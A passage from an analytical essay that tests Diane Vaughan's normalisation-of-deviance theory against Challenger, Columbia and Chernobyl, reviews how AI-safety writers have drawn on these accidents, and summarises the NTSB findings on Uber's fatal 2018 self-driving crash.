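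In 1992 a manager of the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on the parachutes than on the joints. A failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. His remark supports Vaughan's view that managers did not see erosion as a threat to the crew. It also supports her critics' case, because it suggests that money determined which problems got attention.

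Vaughan argued that nobody outside the booster project stopped the cycle because of structural secrecy, the unintended concealment that comes from hierarchy and division of labour. At the lowest level of a flight readiness review, engineers might argue all day over thick packets of charts. By the top level, the same subject took up two pages and ten minutes, and most of the doubts had disappeared. Safety staff depended on the project's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

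The order in which information arrived could mislead even people who received all of it. Several flights without damage might follow one with damage, which made a repair seem successful. Some damage, such as that from the cold launch of January 1985, seemed to result from conditions that would not recur. Later, damage became so common that new cases seemed routine.

Vaughan wrote that everyone knew about the recurring damage and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. This is too generous to the people who did the reporting. Moore and Aldrich had not heard about the launch constraint, and Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to delete a sentence about the cold from its August 1985 briefing. Structural secrecy can explain why headquarters did not notice that anything was missing, but it does not explain the decision to delete the sentence.

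### The amoral calculator

Vaughan contrasted her account with the "amoral calculator", a term that Robert Kagan and John Scholz had used in 1984 for managers who break the law when they expect to gain from it. Vaughan described the model in detail in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*. In this model, managers under competitive pressure violate a rule when the gain *b* exceeds the expected penalty *pc*, where *c* is the penalty and *p* is the probability of suffering it. The natural remedy is to increase *p* with more inspections or *c* with harsher punishment.

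She accepted that some cases fit. Executives in the American electrical industry admitted that they had known their price-fixing was illegal. Ford compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto with a monetary value for the lives a redesign would save. But researchers had rarely been able to observe such decisions directly, and there was little evidence that they were typical. In one set of 17 case studies of misconduct by public bodies, only two contained signs of careful weighing of costs and benefits.

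Vaughan pointed out that even NASA's harshest critics had not accused its managers of knowingly risking lives to keep *Challenger* on schedule. Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), a blog post comparing her book with Allan McDonald's memoir, quotes her list of these critics, which includes Feynman, Boisjoly and McDonald himself. The absence of this accusation is some evidence for her account, though critics may avoid an accusation only because they cannot prove it.

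A better argument is that a selfish calculation would also have favoured waiting, unless the managers thought the danger was tiny. Losing a shuttle would cost NASA and Thiokol far more than a delay. Statisticians later estimated the chance of disaster from information available that night, and even at their lower estimate of 13 per cent, launching made no commercial sense. It might have made sense at NASA management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The normalisation of deviance explains where such a low figure came from, while the amoral calculator model does not. The two explanations are therefore less opposed than Vaughan suggested, since a manager can calculate selfishly from a risk estimate that colleagues have come to share in good faith.

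Their remedies still differ. Heavier penalties deter people who know they are doing wrong, but do little to correct people who believe they have followed every rule. They may also make those people more reluctant to report problems.

### Groupthink, rule-breaking and normal accidents

People often confuse the normalisation of deviance with "groupthink", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for the way members of a close-knit group suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. Groupthink might describe the silence at the end of the teleconference, when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. It doesn't fit the start of that evening well, when people in three places argued openly, or the preceding years, when several organisations reviewed the joint and engineers were supposed to challenge one another's data.

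Even the final silence of the Thiokol engineers who still objected had more to do with rank and the standard of proof than with a wish for harmony. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a second shuttle, reviewed their testimony. They had felt intimidated by their managers' authority, were used to handing over their analysis and letting managers decide, and lacked the data to argue further.

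Many writers also use "normalisation of deviance" for habitual rule-breaking, such as when skipping a safety check becomes routine. At NASA, the main deviation was in the hardware, because the joint did not perform as its designers had intended. Stricter enforcement could stop staff from skipping checks, but it would not have stopped NASA from flying with eroded O-rings, because people followed approved procedures when they accepted the joint's performance and cleared the flights.

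The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that occasional accidents are unavoidable in some technologies, however careful the staff, because the systems are so complex that small faults combine in ways nobody can foresee, and so tightly coupled that the effects spread before anyone can intervene. *Challenger* does not fit this theory well, because for more than eight years engineers had discussed the part that failed. Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that such a long build-up made the accident preventable. Chernobyl's last minutes look more like a normal accident, because xenon, steam and control rods interacted faster than the crew could respond. But although the crew could not have foreseen the main interactions, specialists had identified them beforehand.

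### Power and personal responsibility

Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture drew attention away from power. Talk of shared beliefs can obscure that some people could overrule others. On the night of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers and managers no longer shared a belief about the joint. Four vice-presidents made the decision, and the engineers had no vote. Silbey (2009) lists both Perrow and Vaughan among the sociologists who have treated the term "safety culture" sceptically, so their disagreement is not about whether it is a good idea.

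Vaughan's best reply concerns the earlier years. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves prepared the charts and risk assessments that supported previous flights. If they had been overruled each time, they would probably have left a trail of objections to flying, but the record instead contains requests for a better joint. Vaughan also gave power some role, since she traced the culture of production to decisions by presidents and Congress. This answers Perrow only in part, because power in Washington may explain why NASA was short of money but not why nobody at Thiokol could outvote Jerald Mason. Vaughan's account explains the long period in which erosion became acceptable better than it explains the final evening, where Perrow's objection is strongest.

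McDonald's memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009), gives individual managers' choices a larger role. He describes Thiokol's commercial worries in detail. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing the contract for the next batch of motors, which together could have cost the company more than $1 billion. An Understanding Society post concludes from his account that senior executives at both organisations were culpable because they put business and the schedule ahead of safety. The post argues that this is not hindsight, because the engineers had documented specific worries for at least a year. They had documented worries about the joint, but NASA did not receive a recommendation to stop flying until the evening before the launch.

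McDonald's own behaviour is perhaps the best argument for personal responsibility, because it shows that the culture did not make it impossible to say no. He worked for the same company under the same pressures, yet he argued for a delay and refused to sign the recommendation to launch.

The best reply is that explaining a decision does not excuse it. A manager can sincerely believe that a joint is safe and still be at fault for not checking. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board accepted that individuals must always take responsibility for their actions, but it denied that resignations and transfers could solve NASA's problems. There was good evidence for this, since the managers responsible for the flawed *Challenger* decisions had moved to other jobs or retired early, and 17 years later different managers made a similar mistake. Vaughan recalls that after she explained the board's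 findings at NASA headquarters, two administrators asked her why the agency could not simply replace the engineers who had raised concerns and then backed down.

### *Columbia* as a test of the theory

On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after the shuttle *Columbia* took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its external tank and struck the left wing. The crew spent 16 days in orbit. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven people aboard.

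The shuttle's specifications did not allow foam to come loose, just as they had not allowed hot gas to reach the O-rings. Yet the foam ramp on the left side of the tank's front attachment had shed pieces on about 10 per cent of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers had treated each case as more experience of flying safely. It compared this experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. NASA had classified earlier losses from that ramp as in-flight anomalies, but managers classified this one as a lesser "action" item. They then postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after *Columbia*'s flight.

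NASA's engineers learned of the strike on *Columbia* the day after launch. They asked for pictures of the wing from the Defense Department, but shuttle managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. The engineers then had to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, although they needed them to find out how serious the damage was. As in the *Challenger* teleconference, managers had reversed the burden of proof and were asking engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

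Without pictures, the engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which they were using a factor of 400 outside the range for which it had been validated. They reported the result as uncertain. A manager condensed their presentation into a short spoken summary for the mission's management team that omitted the uncertainty. Unlike in 1986, safety representatives attended the meetings, but they only listened and agreed.

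These events fit Vaughan's theory closely, but the two accidents also differed in ways that matter for it:

- Foam had no equivalent of the O-ring memos. NASA expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles even before the first flight and had budgeted for repairs, so foam strikes looked like a maintenance problem from the beginning.
- News of the strike on *Columbia* spread quickly through several NASA centres. More people discussed it, and for far longer, than had discussed the O-rings on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.
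- *Columbia*'s management team did not follow its own procedures. It met irregularly and let informal influence shape its decisions, while holding engineers strictly to the rules.

The last difference fits Vaughan's theory poorly, because careful rule-following was central to her explanation of *Challenger*. It also supports Perrow. The management team relied heavily on a tile specialist who had an office in the shuttle programme, although he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the wing's front edge, which was made of a different material. Engineers with less status had to produce data before anyone would listen to them.

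The board's endorsement of the theory is weaker evidence than it appears. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), a volume of NASA history, she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. That chapter also overstates one parallel. NASA raised the booster joint from Criticality 1R to 1 in December 1982, though some documents at Thiokol and Marshall kept the old rating. The chapter instead describes NASA as having demoted the joint from 1 to 1R, much as the agency later downgraded the foam.

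Comparing foam with other problems at NASA gives Vaughan's theory stronger support. The agency stopped flying, sometimes for months, when it found faulty wiring and cracked balls in a set of supporting rods, since either could clearly destroy a shuttle. So managers did not put the schedule ahead of every danger. They delayed flights for problems that everyone recognised as serious and kept flying with ambiguous ones, as the theory would lead one to expect. The board did not try to count the ambiguous problems that were in fact harmless, and one would also need that count to know how good the managers' judgement was.

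### What had become of the 1986 reforms

NASA did much of what the Rogers Commission had asked for, and in some respects more. The board's report and Vaughan's *System Effects* describe what happened next.

| Aim of the reform | What NASA did after 1986 | Position before the loss of *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety staff | Created a headquarters safety office, but each centre kept its own safety organisation | Centre safety offices got their money from the activities they oversaw |
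| Tracking of trends | Set up data systems to record all anomalies | NASA had no systematic way to identify trends and was slow to compile them for the board |
| More attention to unusual problems | Separated "out-of-family" problems from familiar, "in-family" ones | Foam strikes counted as "in-family", so they got less attention |
| Better readiness reviews | Admitted engineers to every level and had astronauts sign the final approval | Senior managers still depended on condensed analysis from below |
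| A realistic schedule | Promised to put safety before the schedule | Budget cuts and a deadline for the International Space Station had brought the pressure back |

Some of these reforms were incomplete from the start. The commission had wanted the new safety office to have direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA, but the office never got it. Other reforms weakened as the White House and Congress reduced the budget. In the 1990s NASA adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", cut safety jobs again and gave more of the work to contractors. The board found one person holding three safety positions at once. The reforms also created false confidence, because many people at NASA thought the agency had changed so much since 1986 that the comparison with Challenger no longer applied.

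Vaughan warns against concluding that the reforms achieved nothing. An accident draws attention to the measures that failed, but nobody can observe the accidents that other measures prevented. NASA flew 87 missions between the two losses. If each had carried a 1 in 100 risk of loss, the chance of completing all of them safely would have been 0.99^87, or about 42 per cent. That record is therefore compatible with reforms that greatly reduced the risk and with reforms that barely changed it.

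The board wanted a technical authority funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It predicted that people inside NASA would resist its proposals. NASA hurried to set up a safety centre before the report came out, then discovered that this was not what the board had in mind. Its attempt to change its culture was equally rushed, and Vaughan noted that the agency was trying to cure its preoccupation with deadlines by setting more of them. On 16 December 2003 it invited proposals for a cultural analysis, with a deadline of 6 January, which it later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months and a transformed culture within three years.

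### What studies in other industries can prove

Researchers have since applied Vaughan's concept beyond spaceflight. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases and found 33 relevant papers on high-risk industries, 14 of them on healthcare. They left out papers that discussed only the shuttle accidents. From the rest they built a model in which people depart from a procedure, suffer no harm and gradually lose their sense of danger. Production pressure, leadership, culture and badly designed procedures make this more likely.

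Their definition covers people who repeatedly depart from standard procedures, whereas Vaughan described people who followed procedures while accepting faulty hardware. Many of their examples are shortcuts, such as hospital staff disconnecting a patient's monitors before the anaesthetic has fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Some are closer to Vaughan's account of the O-rings. A railway study with 28 participants reported that drivers on certain routes never got clear of caution signals, so the warnings became normal.

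The review shows that specialists in many industries recognise the pattern, but it cannot show how often the pattern leads to accidents. Most of the papers were conceptual or relied on secondary data, such as accident reports. One researcher did all the coding, and the model remains untested, as Sedlar and colleagues acknowledge. The selection of cases is also a problem, because anyone who works backwards from an accident will usually find tolerated faults, but might find just as many in an organisation that never had an accident. Vaughan found "acceptable risk" on charts throughout the shuttle programme, which suggests that NASA tolerated many faults that did no harm.

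Data from before an accident are more useful but still ambiguous. The review cites research which found that NASA reported fewer anomalies as successful missions accumulated before each of its two shuttle losses. The researchers thought engineers had probably stopped regarding some faults as worth reporting. Engineers may also have fixed some of the faults, and a count of reports cannot distinguish between these explanations. A proper test would record tolerated deviations in many organisations as they occur, and follow all of them to see which end in harm. Sedlar and colleagues propose experiments with invented scenarios, which could show whether a run of harmless outcomes makes people accept more risk. These would test one part of the theory, but not whether whole organisations behave the same way.

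### How much of the theory fits Chernobyl

Vaughan's account is hard to apply to Chernobyl because the Soviet state deliberately kept nuclear accidents secret. She distinguishes structural secrecy from "individual secrecy", in which people try to keep bad news from their superiors, but neither describes the Soviet case well. NASA lost information on its way up the hierarchy, whereas in the Soviet Union it did not get from the Moscow institutes down to the operators.

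Parts of the theory apply. The Soviet nuclear industry had a strong culture of production, and ministries chose the RBMK largely because its equipment was easier to obtain. Structural secrecy also played a part, since separate ministries designed the reactor and ran the plant. Even the operators had normalised a warning by treating the alarms after emergency shutdowns as false.

The five-step cycle fits the RBMK less well. The void effect is the best candidate, since it rose far above the limit that, according to Dyatlov, the ministry's scientific council had set. The reactors kept running, and years without a disaster may have reassured the designers. But somebody at NASA reviewed the damage, accepted it and signed a document, while the RBMK's designers never listed its departures from the safety rules and so left no comparable record of acceptance. The cycle also fits the control rods poorly.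 The chief designer proposed a limit but never imposed it, which looks more like a warning that nobody acted on than a standard that gradually loosened.

Without records of what the designers said to one another, it is hard to know whether they sincerely believed the reactor was safe. Their claim that the dangerous conditions would never arise suggests that some did. But they also failed to declare the departures, which suggests ordinary rule-breaking by at least some of them, closer to the misconduct that Vaughan had expected to find at NASA but did not.

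Vaughan's theory fits the false explanation of the 1975 Leningrad accident least well. That explanation deprived Chernobyl's operators of a warning about their own type of reactor, and they could not have made up for the missing warning by taking more care in the control room. NASA could have reduced its structural secrecy with fuller charts, better records of trends and safety staff who did their own analysis. Those measures would have done little against Soviet institutions that refused to give their data to an official commission even after the Chernobyl accident.

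## How Challenger and Chernobyl entered writing about AI, 2007 to 2026

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from the two accidents, and some of them conflict. They have cited *Challenger* to show that warnings look clearer afterwards than they did at the time, but also to show that managers ignored a warning nobody could have missed. They have used Chernobyl both as a lesson about organisations and as shorthand for a future disaster that would turn the public or governments against AI.

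### Yudkowsky's argument from hindsight

An early example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hindsight bias* (2007), a blog post about human judgement by a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. After describing the experiments on hindsight, Yudkowsky argued that NASA could not realistically have attended to Challenger's O-rings alone, because nobody knew in advance which warning would matter. NASA would have had to attend to every warning that seemed as severe. He granted that "it could have been done", but said it would have cost much more than repairing one joint. He thought that people who overlook this cost learn lessons that are too specific, as when American regulators banned box-cutters from aircraft after the attacks of September 2001.

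NASA had other serious warnings to deal with. The House Committee on Science and Technology found numerous recurring faults that the agency had not corrected or did not fully understand. The main engines had cracked turbine blades, and the committee considered landings risky even in ideal conditions because of weaknesses in the brakes, tyres and steering. The Rogers Commission held a special hearing on operational hazards that the astronaut office had raised. An official who decided in 1985 to act on every such danger might have grounded the shuttle for years.

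But the O-rings stood out even without hindsight. Managers had regularly waived a launch constraint over them, as AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018) recounts, and Thiokol had already ranked the field joint as its highest concern. The House committee concluded that engineers at NASA and Thiokol had recognised the problem early enough to design and manufacture new joints before the accident.

Precautions also differ in cost. Postponing a launch when a contractor objected would not have been very expensive, unlike redesigning every doubtful part. Dalal and colleagues later estimated that waiting for 60°F would have reduced the risk of a catastrophic joint failure by at least 11 percentage points. Even if nine in ten such objections were baseless, always waiting would reduce the risk by an average of 1.1 percentage points per postponed launch. That would be worthwhile if a postponement cost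 NASA less than about a ninetieth as much as losing a shuttle and its crew.

Such a rule would have produced at least one apparent false alarm that same morning, because Rockwell was worried about ice that played no known part in the accident. It would also have left the defective joint in service. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why NASA put up with the joint for years than as a defence of the decision to launch that day.

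One commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked whether Feynman had also succumbed to hindsight, and suggested he had not. Feynman had looked for a general fault in how NASA judged risk, and examined the engines and software as well as the boosters. His appendix is a good example of the broader kind of lesson Yudkowsky wanted people to learn.

### Could one person have stopped either accident?

*Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, a forum essay from around August 2021, criticized Yudkowsky's reading. It argued that "there were no other warning signs as severe as the O-rings", citing Boisjoly's anger on the eve of the launch. It also argued that NASA's managers could have prevented the Challenger disaster just by doing their jobs, and that Thiokol's engineers should have done more, such as disrupting the launch or speaking to the astronauts.

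The claim about other warnings is too strong, given the faults in the engines and landing gear. An engineer's anger is also a poor measure of danger, because it depends on temperament and on how often managers have turned that engineer down. Boisjoly and Thompson argued with the managers during the break, contrary to the account the essay repeats, in which Thiokol deliberately excluded its engineers from the final discussion. The two engineers had no vote and no way to tell NASA that they still objected.

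For Chernobyl, the essay imagines a guard outside the control room who hears a quarrel and must decide whether to remove Dyatlov. A commenter who cited INSAG-7 replied that television drama had invented the quarrel. He thought the crew had no sign that anything was wrong with the reactor, and that the accident would probably have happened within weeks or months even without Dyatlov. He slightly overstated his case, because the collapse in power and the change to the test conditions gave the crew good reasons to stop. But the guard would have been in a worse position than the essay supposed. Steinberg's commission thought that from about 00:30 an emergency shutdown might itself have damaged the core, so a guard who ordered one could have caused the explosion.

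The essay's author accepted the correction and said that Beirut was the better comparison, because officials there had exchanged letters for years about a store of ammonium nitrate and each had decided it was someone else's responsibility. The essay had already compared AI research to the design of the RBMK, well before the night of the accident. That comparison is more useful than the one with the guard, because it was the reactor's designers who could have made it safe at little risk. Another commenter pointed out that AI has no single control room where one person could intervene, and argued that progress depended on agreement among researchers, which threats from outsiders would make harder to reach.

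### Do the accidents show catastrophe without competition?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside gave the two accidents a larger role in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They treat competition between AI developers and failures inside organisations as separate sources of danger. Their examples of competition include the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to develop in only 25 months, and the Boeing aircraft whose two crashes killed 346 people. They use *Challenger* and Chernobyl to show that catastrophe can happen even when competitive pressure is low. They argue that the space race had largely faded by 1986 and that Chernobyl was a state project without international competition.

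If they are right, an agreement to end the race between AI companies would still leave a serious risk of accidents. *Organizational Risks*, on the AI Safety Book website that accompanies Hendrycks's textbook, now gives students a blunter version of this view in a model answer, which attributes the *Challenger* disaster to "organizational negligence, not competition".

The shuttle's history does not support such a clear separation. According to the House committee, Congress and the administration expected "internationally competitive flight costs" in the near term. NASA's attempt to become a "quasicompetitive business operation" shifted its priorities from safety towards productivity. The Rogers Commission found that promises to customers had become a requirement to launch a certain number of flights on time. NASA usually agreed when customers asked to change launch dates, and never charged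 the penalties it could have imposed. One request, to delay a Westar satellite, changed the payloads of four flights. Thiokol also faced possible competition, since NASA was considering a second supplier of boosters.

Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge part of this when they blame "a launch culture characterized by maintaining the pace of launches", but they do not explain why NASA felt it had to do so. Much of the pressure came from customers and the government, as it did in a different form at Chernobyl.

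| Source of pressure | *Challenger* | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Foreign launch services; a possible second booster supplier | No comparable commercial rival |
| Customers | Satellite owners with launch dates | The Kiev grid, whose controller delayed the test into the night |
| Government | A demand for routine, cost-effective flights | A wish for cheap electricity and more oil and gas to export |

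Chernobyl is the better example of an accident without competition, although there was still outside pressure. IFRF's *Lessons and doubts from the Chernobyl disaster*, a blog post based on the historian Serhii Plokhy's work, puts the choice of reactor first among the causes. According to the post, planners preferred the RBMK because it was expected to produce twice the power of the main alternative at a lower price.

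A narrower version of the argument still holds. Production pressure can arise without a race between rivals, and even from a lack of alternatives. The Rogers Commission attributed the "relentless pressure" for more flights to the country's reliance on the shuttle as its principal launcher. It also thought that NASA might have coped with the schedule if it had kept the thorough procedures of the Apollo programme. Apollo had stronger safety checks even though it faced more competition, during the space race. This is only one comparison, and Apollo had its own fatal fire in 1967, but it suggests that an organisation's checks have an effect separate from the pressure on it.

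The narrower argument also complicates one of the remedies in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. To reduce racing, the paper suggests that governments might eventually need direct control of general-purpose AI, perhaps through a joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But NASA and the Soviet nuclear industry were both government-run. A single public AI project might remove the fear of losing to a competitor while creating a new pressure to justify its cost to the governments funding it.

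The paper's account of Chernobyl emphasizes the operators' mistakes. It says a poorly prepared night crew mishandled the test, and that a questioning attitude might have prevented the explosion. It mentions design flaws elsewhere, but does not explain that the designers knew about the flaw in the control rods and the crew did not. More questions in the control room might have led the crew to abandon the test, but only people in the Moscow institutes could have asked why a known fault in the emergency shutdown had not been fixed two years after its discovery.

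### Building a safety culture before an accident

In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim asks whether AI developers could acquire the safety culture that INSAG had called for. He considers it essential because audits and standards become formalities in companies that do not care about safety. But he finds that AI lacks several conditions that helped other industries. Airlines and nuclear operators broadly agree on which accidents they are trying to prevent, while AI researchers disagree about the main risks. Many of those risks are rare or lie in the future, and they may fall mostly on people outside the company, so staff get few reminders of the danger. A checklist for current faults may also not help with future ones. AI companies have also inherited habits of openness from universities and of speed from start-ups.

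Manheim traces the modern idea of safety culture mainly to the reforms that followed the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although INSAG introduced the term only after Chernobyl. One reader of his work concluded from such history that industries adopt a safety culture only after a loss, usually of human life. If that is generally true, AI companies will probably not build one in time.

As the same reader noticed, Three Mile Island is a counterexample, because it had no known death toll. It received enormous publicity, and Manheim credits public pressure with the reforms. Soviet officials concealed the Leningrad accident, which had no such effect. According to IFRF, other plants received instructions for improving their control rods, but Chernobyl's operators did not know the details of the accident and considered the issue minor. Deaths are also not enough to make a reform last, since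 NASA lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*. These few cases suggest that industries learn more from accidents they cannot hide, whether or not anyone dies. If so, AI developers have some chance of learning from near misses, provided they publish them.

Manheim proposes that companies look for future risks systematically, use red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system fail) and submit to audits. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites his paper in describing the IAEA's visits to nuclear plants to assess their safety culture, and recommends similar audits of AI developers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that scholars who borrow from nuclear safety regulation in this way tend to be optimistic about it. A later paper, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), is more cautious and warns against treating culture as a component that a company can install.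 It describes culture as what makes it acceptable for a junior operator to overrule a senior one. By that standard, an auditor would learn more from the last few times a junior engineer stopped something than from a written safety policy.

*Reflections on safety*, an essay written for the OECD's AI policy website 38 years after *Challenger*, makes a more personal argument. Its writer, a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on risk standards for AI, was at a launch console when an uncrewed rocket carrying cargo to the International Space Station exploded. The essay takes three warnings from Feynman's appendix: NASA put its schedule ahead of safety, did not fully understand the O-ring problem and had a poor safety culture. It finds the same faults in AI companies that plan to keep scaling up their models as the models approach dangerous capabilities, and to evaluate the risks afterwards.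 *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) later made a fuller argument about such companies.

The essay wrongly says the Rogers Commission found that the true root cause was a poor safety culture. The commission named the failed joint and a flawed decision to launch. The comparison between O-rings and AI models also needs care. Thiokol had measured how slowly cold rubber recovered its shape, but managers at Thiokol and NASA failed to use what their engineers knew. With AI models, the essay argues, nobody yet has the understanding needed to predict the risks reliably. Better communication might have saved *Challenger*, but it would not give AI developers that understanding. The essay therefore calls for more investment in AI designs whose safety developers could prove.

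Manheim's model of a good safety culture is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight. The Navy set it up in 1963 after losing the submarine *Thresher*, and has not lost a certified submarine since. The *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968, had not been certified, partly because of schedule pressure. This record is encouraging, but one uncertified loss is a small basis for comparison. Everyone involved in SUBSAFE also agrees that seawater must stay out of the hull, and Manheim thinks AI developers lack that kind of agreement.

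### "AI's Chernobyl" as a forecast

Other writers use Chernobyl to predict how people will react to a future AI disaster, and say little about why the reactor exploded. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) warned that one large accident could destroy public trust in AI, bring heavy regulation and let China overtake the United States. It cited statistical work associating Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. It added that countries were more than 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl.

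Those figures probably overstate the effect of public fear. Other changes during the period may explain part of the association, and American utilities had been cancelling reactors before 1979 as costs rose. The Soviet Union, where the public had little say, restarted Chernobyl's surviving reactors. Just Security's proposals do not depend on the exact size of the backlash. It recommended that the government keep its experts at the AI Safety Institute, collect reports of AI incidents centrally and agree with companies in advance on how to respond to a crisis.

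In 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of a leading AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. According to Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the executive feared that governments would otherwise do nothing until a much larger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell did not name the executive, so outsiders cannot check the remark. In Russell's account, the executive hoped for the regulation that Just Security feared as an overreaction.

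The word "Chernobyl" is now so common that it has lost much of its connection with either argument. In November 2026, Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* reported a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that an AI catastrophe of this kind was only a matter of time.

The Soviet response to Chernobyl only partly supports the hope that a disaster would lead to good regulation. The authorities soon announced changes to the remaining RBMKs that addressed the real faults, but they blamed the operators in the account they gave abroad, and INSAG did not correct that account until 1992. A foreign government that wrote new rules in the first year would have learned mainly about disciplining operators, with almost no information about the control rods' part in the accident.

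## Official investigations of self-driving car developers, 2018 to 2024

Investigators gained access to the internal records of AI developers after two crashes involving self-driving cars. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

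Only the Uber investigation was independent. It was run by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that looks for the causes of accidents without assigning blame. The fullest account of the Cruise crash comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to examine what Cruise had told regulators.

### What the Uber car detected

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph after dark, under automatic control, with one operator in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

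| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None at first, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
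| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no basis for predicting that she would keep crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw jaywalkers.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard or the operator was meant to take over, but the operator got no alert during that time. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact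 and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

That left the operator as the only safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it during automatic driving, partly because the Volvo and Uber radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

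### Uber's missing safety management

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

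Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations managed safety as an extra duty, without experience in the field. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight and lack of precautions against complacency as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also faulted Arizona's oversight. According to Fortune (2018), the state had taken no action despite public signs of trouble, including another Uber crash in Pittsburgh a few days earlier.

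The investigators provided one link to Chernobyl by citing a 1993 British committee on nuclear safety for their definition of safety culture. As in INSAG-7, their evidence of a poor safety culture included something that had not affected the accident, Uber's failure to enforce its drug tests. The unwatched recordings are better evidence, because regular checks might have stopped the phone use that led to the crash.

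The NTSB's findings suggest a parallel between how Uber's and NASA's managers treated their backups, though the NTSB did not make the comparison itself. Many NASA officials kept relying on the secondary O-ring after tests had shown that it might not seal. Uber relied on people to step in when its software failed, although research had long shown that people are poor at monitoring machines that seldom go wrong, and it then reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

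The comparison is weaker on accepted risk. NASA formally accepted the erosion, whereas Uber had no adequate process for assessing such risks. There is no record of Uber loosening a standard step by step, as NASA did with the boosters in Vaughan's account. In that respect Uber was more like the RBMK's designers. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, did see complacency born of success, writing in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person partly because "everything was going so well". That resembles Feynman's complaint about NASA, but this reason does not appear in the Board's main findings.

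### Robbie Miller's email

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, warned executives and lawyers by email about the test programme. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". Gizmodo reported that the recipients included Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving division. Alphr's *Uber aware cars were "routinely in accidents" just days before fatal accident* describes Miller's complaint that accidents went unreviewed for days or weeks. He also criticised the backup drivers' behaviour and asked Uber to put a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

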